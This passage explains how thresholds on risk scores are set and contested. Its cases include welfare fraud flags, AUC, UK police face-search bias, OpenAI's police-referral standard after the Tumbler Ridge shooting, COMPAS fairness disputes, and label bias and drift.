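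| Rule | Flagged | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone above 9% | 4,500 | 700 | 3,800 | 500 | 8,800 |
| Staff can handle 1,500 cases | 1,500 | 400 | 1,100 | 800 | 9,100 |
| Quota of 6,000 cases | 6,000 | 775 | 5,225 | 425 | 9,475 |

The capacity threshold does almost as well as the cost rule here, because people with a 10% risk are barely worth flagging at this ratio. It also needs only a correct ranking, not calibrated scores. But it makes each person's treatment depend on things unrelated to them. If a third of the investigators left, some of the people with a 20% risk would no longer be flagged.

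To fill its quota, the office has to flag 1,500 people with a 5% risk. That catches another 75 positives but adds 1,425 false positives, or 19 for each positive caught, when the office thought only ten were worth accepting. An office with enough staff for 6,000 cases would do the same harm if it flagged enough people to keep everyone busy. It makes more sense to treat capacity as a ceiling, and to stop earlier if the next person's risk is below the threshold implied by the ten-to-one ratio.

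Local quotas, like those in Los Angeles and Chicago, also distort who is flagged, because someone in a quiet district can make the list with a lower score than someone left off it in a violent district. A quota can also change from day to day. Reports suggest this happened with Lavender when commanders demanded more targets.

### What AUC leaves out

Developers often defend a model with a measure called *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of positives caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive person scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

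The area under the curve (AUC) combines a model's performance at all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many errors the model makes at the one the operator uses. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten people, five of them positive. From lowest score to highest, the first model ranks them − − − + − + − + + +, and the second ranks them − − − − + + + + − +. The first has the higher AUC, but the second is more accurate when each uses its best threshold.

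| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Best possible accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| False positives if it must catch all five positives | 2 | 1 |
| Positives caught if it may make no false positives | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows follow from the same rankings. A hospital that must not miss a case of sepsis would prefer the second model, while a court that wants to avoid jailing anyone needlessly would prefer the first. The AUC doesn't determine which model is better, because that depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

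AUC also doesn't depend on calibration or the base rate. Halving every calibrated score leaves the order, and therefore the AUC, the same, but a 9% threshold would then flag only people whose true risk is above 18%. A model can also have the same AUC in two populations but good precision in one and poor precision in the other, as the table of base rates in the previous section implies.

Researchers took up AUC in the 1990s partly because it let them compare models without specifying how harmful each kind of error would be, which they often thought was unknown or hard to measure. This is still a reasonable use, especially if one model's curve is higher than the other's at every point, since that model is then better at any threshold. But in the usual process, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe it, developers pick a model by its AUC and then choose thresholds for it, so the debate about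 thresholds may start from the wrong model, given how harmful each kind of error is. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court case about the sentencing tool COMPAS, arguments about the tool's accuracy relied on AUC. A review cited by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues found that most validation studies of sentencing tools reported no other measure of performance.

### Changing the answer without changing the model

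An agency can build its judgment of how serious each kind of mistake is into a model during training. Philadelphia's probation department did this with a model that Geoffrey Barnes and Jordan Hyatt described in 2012. The model classed people starting probation as high risk if it forecast that they would commit a serious crime within two years, moderate risk if it forecast only a lesser one, and low risk if it forecast none. The developers asked officials how they weighed the different mistakes and tuned the model to match. This made the officials discuss the weights openly, which few agencies do. They also had to consider staffing, because giving more weight to misses puts more people in the high-risk group, which needed closer supervision.

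In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from a tool that advised officers whether to detain or release people facing deportation, Reuters reported in 2018. Officers could still override the tool and release someone. Under the cost rule, never recommending release is like setting the threshold at zero, which makes sense only if needless detention does no harm or a miss is infinitely bad. The change didn't require new data or a better model, and it wouldn't have affected the AUC of the underlying scores.

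### UK police searches for faces

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Each custody photograph gets a score for how similar the two faces are, not how likely the person is to have committed a crime. Photographs that score above the threshold go on a list of possible matches for an officer to check.

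The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. In the test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The researchers ran some searches with another picture of the volunteer in the database and others without one.

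The table shows how often the software found the true match when there was one. The other columns give false positive rates, which here mean the share of searches for someone *not* in the database that returned at least one wrong face.

| Threshold | True match found | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
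| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were also much more common for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for White women. That ratio is imprecise because, judging by the number of volunteers, the 0.1% represents about one search, but the gap is much too large to be chance.

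Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, so the groups no longer differed in their false match rates. It also made the software miss more true matches, unevenly across groups. The software found 98% of the true matches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. If the police used this setting, the extra misses would mainly harm victims whose cases stayed unsolved.

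A false match harms someone whose picture is in the database and who may become a suspect. That person is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the suspect's photograph. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the photographs used in police searches had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, although they accounted for 1% of the arrests.

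#### A higher threshold for one month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the results became public. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which show that the council ordered a higher threshold and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. According to the documents, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

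How much the police lost in the fall from 56% to 14% depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office and the council wouldn't disclose the settings. If the threshold went from 0.80 to 0.90 and the software found true matches about as often as in the test, roughly 15% of searches would have returned a true match before the change, and most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But the test photographs were mostly clear, and pictures from security cameras often aren't. If true matches in blurry pictures tend to get lower scores, the higher threshold could have removed many of them too. We can't tell from the number of leads alone whether the police were right to complain, but they could have found out by following up a sample of the matches that disappeared.

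The Home Office replied that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check each possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it. Police forces reissued their training after the test, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It also bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to start testing it in operations in early 2026. As of November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

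These checks should catch many errors, but an officer who compares the two photographs is repeating the test on the same data, and the same resemblance may mislead them. Other evidence, such as where the person was at the time, is a better second test.

The Home Office also said the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". It said the software found more than 99% of true matches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 and lower reach that figure, and at those thresholds Black women had false positive rates of 9.9% or more. The rates in police use could be higher, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test database and every added photograph is another chance for a false match. By a rough calculation that treats those chances as independent, the 0.2% rate at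 a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19%.

### OpenAI and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge

Technology companies face a similar choice when their users seem dangerous. OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, scans conversations with automated tools and sends suspicious ones to trained staff. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these reviewers read the flagged messages in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The most serious cases go to the police. There are therefore at least two thresholds, one in the software and one in the reviewers' instructions, and the second is expressed in words rather than as a number.

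In June 2025, OpenAI flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from British Columbia, Canada, after conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Fortune (2026). The company banned the account but didn't contact the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself.

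Global News reports that OpenAI said it had not found "credible or imminent planning" in the account in 2025. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI described a revised standard, under which staff look for "an imminent and credible risk". A user can now meet the criteria without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI wrote that it would report the same account if it discovered it under the new rules.

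The main change is from "planning" to "risk". Reviewers can find a plan in the messages, but to identify a risk they have to judge what the person might do. The new wording also requires the danger to be "imminent and credible", which, read literally, is stricter than "credible or imminent". How much the threshold has dropped depends on how reviewers apply the new wording.

OpenAI wrote in late February that it had improved its criteria "several months ago", which suggests it revised them before the attack. If so, the company had a standard that would have covered Van Rootselaar's account but hadn't applied it to her old messages. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

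#### British Columbia's lawsuit

The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in September 2026. It claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack, as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. It also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled members of the safety team who recommended contacting the police. That allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has tested either claim. The case centres on a duty to warn that courts have never applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

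In December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss this and related lawsuits. It argued that it doesn't have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those numbers support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot often declined to help her, but not its decision against calling the police. Depending on what she asked for and when, they could even suggest that the company had plenty of warning.

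The claim about one telephone call is hard to assess because it depends on what the police would have done. They might have visited her, found no grounds to act and left. Even if a call would have prevented this attack, whether the threshold was wrong depends on how many other accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have reported them all, but with 50,000 the same rule would have sent the police far more accounts than they could properly investigate. Only OpenAI knows the number, and it hasn't published it.

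#### Visible misses and hidden false reports

After a disaster, people learn whom the system failed to flag, and the victims' families can sue. Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. A minister is unlikely to make a similar threat on behalf of a novelist or an angry teenager whom the police visited for no good reason. Most such errors are likely to stay hidden, like the Border Patrol's mistaken stops. A company that responds only to public pressure will therefore tend to lower its threshold.

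The cost rule supports this less than it first seems to, because a miss matters only to the extent that a report would have prevented the attack. Suppose missing a preventable mass shooting is 1,000 times as bad as a false report. If a report would always prevent the shooting, OpenAI should report anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of carrying one out. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, the ratio falls to 100 and the threshold rises to about 1%. Each false report also does more harm when there are more of them. Suppose that in one quarter reviewers see 200 users with a 20% chance of violence and 2,000 with a 2% chance. Reporting the first group gives the police 40 real threats and 160 false ones. Adding the second group brings another 40 real threats and 1,960 false ones. If the police have time to investigate only 300 cases properly, and can't tell the groups apart, they could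 find fewer real threats with the longer list than with the shorter one.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company says these reports are helping to disrupt violent plots. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revised criteria led to more reports (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also did not disclose how many reports led to arrests or charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but not the reports the company makes to police on its own initiative.

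OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that its referrals help. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo's summary, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or led to an innocent man being held for almost two months. An arrest doesn't prove there was a plot, so the case shouldn't be counted as a success before a court has decided it.

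David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has called for a national threshold for AI companies, and an opinion article in The Tyee (2026) argues that legislation should define when these companies must refer flagged conversations to the authorities. A legal threshold would be public and apply equally to every company. But legislators face the same pressure as companies after an attack, and a company that could be punished for missing a threat but not for a false report would have good reason to report almost everyone it flagged. A law could reduce that incentive by requiring companies to publish how many of their reports were unfounded. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it hasn't committed to including even the number of referrals by country.

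## Can one threshold treat groups with different base rates fairly?

A single public threshold can still produce far more false positives in one group than in another, as it did in the British face searches. A public controversy over whether this is unfair began in 2016 with a tool called COMPAS. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using the defendant's criminal record and a questionnaire of more than 130 items. Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial.

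### ProPublica and Northpointe

*Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), begins with two arrests. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, was arrested after she and a friend briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter. She had a juvenile record for minor offences, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, was arrested for shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse, and Borden had no new charges.

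Two cases can't show how often a tool is wrong, so the reporters also matched the scores of 7,214 defendants to later court records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more (medium or high risk in COMPAS) as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
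| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, emphasised precision. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias, because flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to be arrested again. Black and white defendants with the same score also had similar rearrest rates. Among those who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again.

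Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the number of false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Counting only high scores made the disparity larger, with a false positive rate three times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica added that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later outcome. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because COMPAS asks about many other things, some of which may also predict arrest.

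### How both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two sides' measures in one equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, *p* the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the precision, and FNR (false negative rate) the miss rate. The system correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by 1 − *p*, the share that is truly negative, gives the FPR.

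Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the group with a base rate of 50%, it catches 325 of the 500 positives and wrongly flags 217 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 43%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, it catches 195 of the 300 positives and wrongly flags 130 of the 700 negatives, a false positive rate of 19%. If the base rates differ and precision is the same, the false positive rate and the miss rate can't both be equal in both groups.

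The equation doesn't show that the gap in Broward County had to be as large as it was. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies the ratio by 1.6, and the lower miss rate for Black defendants multiplies it by another 1.4, while the slightly higher precision for Black defendants reduces it by 15%. Chouldechova calculates that making the false positive rates equal while keeping precision equal would have required the miss rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to about 70%.

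Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

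All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. Let *x* be the average score of the positives and *y* that of the negatives, with both values the same across groups. If one group has a base rate of 50% and the other 30%, then 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.3. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so every positive gets a score of 100% and every negative a score of zero.

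If the conditions hold only approximately, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the tool must predict nearly perfectly. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including a judge who estimates risk without software. Later researchers have extended the theorem. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

ProPublica reported these results in December 2016 under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The theorem shows only that the groups must differ on at least one measure. Whether that difference is a bias depends on which measure ought to be equal, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

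### One threshold for everyone

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) argues for holding everyone to the same standard of risk. Under the cost rule, a court should detain people whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the relative harm of wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone. If those harms are the same for everyone, so is the threshold.

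"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates the effects of equalising error rates, using a model built from the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants. The model predicted new arrests for violence, and the simulated court always detained 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, the court detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising these false positive rates required a higher threshold for Black defendants and a lower one for white defendants. About 14% of the people detained under these separate thresholds were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. An equal number of riskier defendants were released in their place, and violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7%.

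They also argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, as well as on the threshold. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people and have a base rate of 20%. Everyone in A has a 20% risk. In B, half have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. A court that detains everyone above 30% detains nobody from A and 500 people from B. Of those 500, 325 would not have reoffended. B's false positive rate is therefore 41% and A's is zero, even though the base rates are equal, the scores are accurate and the threshold is the same.

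But the same figures could come from discrimination. Perhaps people in A differ in risk as much as people in B, and the developer left out the facts that distinguish them. Giving everyone in A a score of 20% would still be calibrated, and it would keep A's riskiest members out of jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who protects white defendants this way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares it to redlining, in which banks judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their income and credit history. A single threshold is therefore only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to, and calibration is a weak test of those estimates.

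COMPAS fails this test for women. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 had a new arrest, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5, so a single score threshold flags women at a lower level of risk than men. Northpointe offers a separate assessment for women, which Broward County didn't use. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore support taking sex into account, although many people's first idea of fairness is to ignore it.

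It can also be unclear which risk estimate is the right one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Several models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual prisoners. Someone just above the threshold under one model may be below it under another, and a rule that equally risky people should be treated equally doesn't determine which model to use. An operator also has some room to choose the model with the smallest gaps between groups while losing little accuracy.

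### Equal error rates

A calibrated score can still lead to jail for a defendant who would never have reoffended. Chouldechova shows how the gap in false positive rates leads to a gap in punishment. If flagged defendants served a year longer than others, then among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. The gap in false positive rates persisted among people with few earlier arrests, so long records don't fully explain it. She suggests that the best option may sometimes be to accept unequal precision and use a different threshold for each group to bring the error rates closer together.

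*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) calls unequal error rates "highly suggestive" of a problem, and considers it reasonable to conclude that a decision rule is unbiased if two groups have the same pattern of errors. But groups A and B show that error rates can differ even when nobody has done anything wrong. Equal rates don't rule out bias either, since an official could reach them by holding the groups to different standards. A gap in error rates is a good reason to look for missing features or bad labels, but it isn't proof of either.

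The false positive rate also depends on who enters the system. Suppose police arrest another 800 people from group B for trivial offences, and none of them is flagged or reoffends. B's false positive rate falls from 41% to 20%, although the court still needlessly detains the same 325 people. Police could therefore make the court's tool look fairer by arresting more low-risk people.

In the United States, race-specific thresholds would also face a legal obstacle. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that courts presume government decisions based explicitly on race are suspect, though they sometimes allow them for a compelling purpose. If a county detained white defendants with scores above 4 but Black defendants only with scores above 6, it would have to justify detaining a white defendant with a score of 5 when it would release a Black defendant with the same score.

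### What the flag leads to

The same errors can favour either group, depending on what happens to the people flagged. If a high score means jail, Broward's error rates favour white defendants. If it means drug treatment or help finding work, white defendants who need help are more likely to be overlooked, because their miss rate is 48%. Chouldechova therefore qualifies her analysis of punishment. She notes that the US federal courts use a different score mainly to direct efforts to reduce risk, which may benefit people with high scores.

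*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) applies this reasoning to diabetes screening. Suppose screening is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 1.5% chance of having the disease. That threshold covers 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. An operator could instead set a different threshold for each group to screen about 85% of each. This would make every group worse off, because it would screen some White patients who don't need the test and leave out some Black, Hispanic and Asian patients who do.

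That example concerns equal screening rates rather than equal error rates. A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), concludes more broadly that common mathematical definitions of fairness typically lead to policies that are worse than some available alternative by every goal the policymaker cares about.

Weighing consequences can favour different thresholds for different groups. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that detaining Black defendants may do more harm to society than detaining white defendants. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless detention, a threshold of 20% minimises expected harm. If needless detention does twice as much harm in one group, the threshold for that group rises to 33%.

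Someone has to estimate these harms, and an official who can assign a different harm to each group can justify almost any pair of thresholds, whereas anyone with the court records can count false positives. Publishing the assumed harms would at least let people dispute them. A court can also reduce the harm of being flagged by changing what happens to flagged people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervision outside jail and support services for people who are released. Someone wrongly flagged who has to check in by phone loses much less than someone who spends months in a cell.

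The Broward scores predict arrests rather than the target outcome itself. If they accurately measured the risk of that outcome, one threshold would be a sensible starting point, with exceptions where a flag harms some people more than others.

### The label comes first

Every term in Chouldechova's equation depends on the label. The base rates of 51% and 39% are rates of *re-arrest*, and nobody knows the rates of reoffending. Chouldechova warns that if police catch reoffenders at different rates in different groups, fairness tests based on arrests may be misleading.

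Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 65% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others. Police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, regardless of whether the tool flagged them. An auditor counts anyone the police didn't catch as a non-reoffender.

| | True figures, both groups | Measured where police catch 90% | Measured where police catch 60% |
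|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Miss rate | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 23% | 29% |
| Precision | 68% | 62% | 41% |

The tool treats the groups identically, but the auditor measures different base rates for them, and the tool seems biased against the group with more uncaught reoffenders. Raising that group's threshold to correct the apparent bias would make the tool treat the groups differently.

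Bad labels can also hide a difference in base rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, and police catch 54% of reoffenders in the first group and 90% in the second, both groups have a recorded base rate of 27%. An auditor relying on those records would wrongly conclude that the impossibility results don't apply.

Arrest records in Broward County could understate or overstate reoffending by Black defendants relative to white defendants. Police in other states made arrests for a smaller share of assaults by Black offenders than by white ones, while drug arrests in Oakland were concentrated in largely non-white neighbourhoods. ProPublica's definition of reoffending included many kinds of crime, so either bias could have affected it. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for testing how much a fairness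 finding depends on assumptions about unrecorded offences. In two criminal justice datasets, even small biases in the arrest labels were enough to put the conclusions in doubt.

Label bias also weakens the case for one threshold, because that approach calls for the most accurate risk estimates available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a model can get better at predicting arrests while getting worse at predicting crime. Suppose two men each have three past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. He has probably committed fewer crimes than the other man, because police there catch a larger share of offences. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood gives him the higher score, because he is more likely to be caught again. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, leaving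 it out gives a better estimate of his risk of crime.

The general rule is to leave out a feature if it is linked to more arrests but less crime, or to fewer arrests but more crime, among people who are otherwise alike in the data. Developers can check the link with arrests in their own records, but they have to assume the link with crime because the records don't show undetected offences.

### An error in ProPublica's data

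Even the re-arrest rates in ProPublica's two-year dataset were wrong. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found the error by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica's criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. Yet the dataset included 998 people screened after that date, all of whom had been arrested again.

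ProPublica kept anyone who had been observed for two years or had a new arrest within two years. Among people screened too late to be observed for two years, this rule correctly removed those with no new arrest but kept those with one. When Barenstein applied the same cutoff date to everyone, the overall re-arrest rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
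|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after its mistake is corrected. The false positive rates stayed the same because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the correction removed none of them. The miss rates barely changed because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998 extra people and 63% of the other reoffenders.

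The correction matters more for Northpointe's defence. About half of the flagged white defendants and 45% of the flagged Black defendants had no new arrest, more than either side had reported. The gap in precision grew from four percentage points to six, which somewhat weakened the claim that a flag meant the same for both races. Northpointe and many academics had analysed the same data without noticing the error. The academics were using it as a standard test for new definitions of fairness.

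After the correction, which dropped 998 people, the base rates still differ, by 13 percentage points instead of 12, so the two sides' measures still conflict. The corrected data also still leave out any offences that the police missed.

### Later work on fairness and faulty labels

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames "the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending" for much of the problem. It also reports that a standard model amplified the racial bias in rearrest data by 10.66 percentage points. A better label wouldn't necessarily stop this kind of amplification, because a threshold turns moderate differences in risk into a yes or a no. In ProPublica's original data, the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants differed by 12 points, but COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, a gap of 24 points.

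Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for the people a system accepts, such as a lender's records of who repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a system trained to look fair among those people can do so by accepting similar people from each group, though it may still treat the people it rejects unfairly. The proposed remedy is to predict the missing outcomes and measure fairness for the whole population, which works only as well as those predictions.

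Checking fairness against bad labels can make a system seem fairer when it is becoming less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which tested models that outline objects in pictures, calls this the *biased ruler effect*. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels so they could compare each model's apparent performance with its true performance. In a set of celebrity photographs, when they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean ones.

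Requiring equal flag rates avoids using the label to measure fairness, but it can still leave gaps between groups when the labels are biased. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested this in a simulation of bank lending with biased repayment records. Equal approval rates removed every gap between the groups when the bias shifted all of one group's labels by the same amount, but not when the bias was less regular. Every other fairness rule in the simulation relied on the biased repayment records and failed with both kinds of bias.

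## What happens when the definition of the label changes?

*Label drift* is a change over time in what counts as a positive case. An operator can still compare one year with the next if the label is wrong in the same way every year, but not if the label changes. Sometimes the change is deliberate, as when Chicago's police went from predicting who would be killed to predicting who would be a victim or an offender in a shooting.

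A label's definition can also change without any new rule. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that forces had failed to record about a third of the violent offences reported to them. Forces then began to record more of them, and recorded violence rose steeply, although the law on assault had not changed and the national crime survey, which asks people directly about their experiences, showed no such rise. A model trained on police records from both periods would have learned from two different labels with the same name.

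*Base-rate shift* is a change in how common positive cases are while their definition stays the same, such as a real rise in fraud during a recession. Machine-learning texts often call this "label drift" or "label shift", so a data scientist may use "label drift" to mean a change in the base rate while a lawyer takes it to mean a change in the definition. The same texts use "concept drift" for a change in how features relate to the label, which covers both a new definition and a change in people's behaviour.

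### Splitting a rise in flags

Take the welfare office that scores 100,000 people, catches 800 of 1,000 serious frauds and flags 5,750 people in all. A year later it flags 14,730. Suppose four things happened in between:

- Serious fraud became half as common again.
- Rents rose and many honest claimants moved house. The model treats moving as a sign of fraud, so its false positive rate went from 5% to 6%.
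- The office began to count careless errors as fraud, which added 2,000 positives. It relabelled its old cases and retrained the model, which catches 80% of the new positives too.
- The office lowered the threshold. The system now catches 90% of positives, and its false positive rate has doubled to 12%.

The table adds these changes one at a time.

| | Positives | Caught | Wrongly flagged | All flags | Added flags | Precision |
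|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 | | 14% |
| More serious fraud (base-rate shift) | 1,500 | 1,200 | 4,925 | 6,125 | 375 | 20% |
| Honest people move house (features) | 1,500 | 1,200 | 5,910 | 7,110 | 985 | 17% |
| Careless errors count (label drift) | 3,500 | 2,800 | 5,790 | 8,590 | 1,480 | 33% |
| Lower threshold | 3,500 | 3,150 | 11,580 | 14,730 | 6,140 | 21% |

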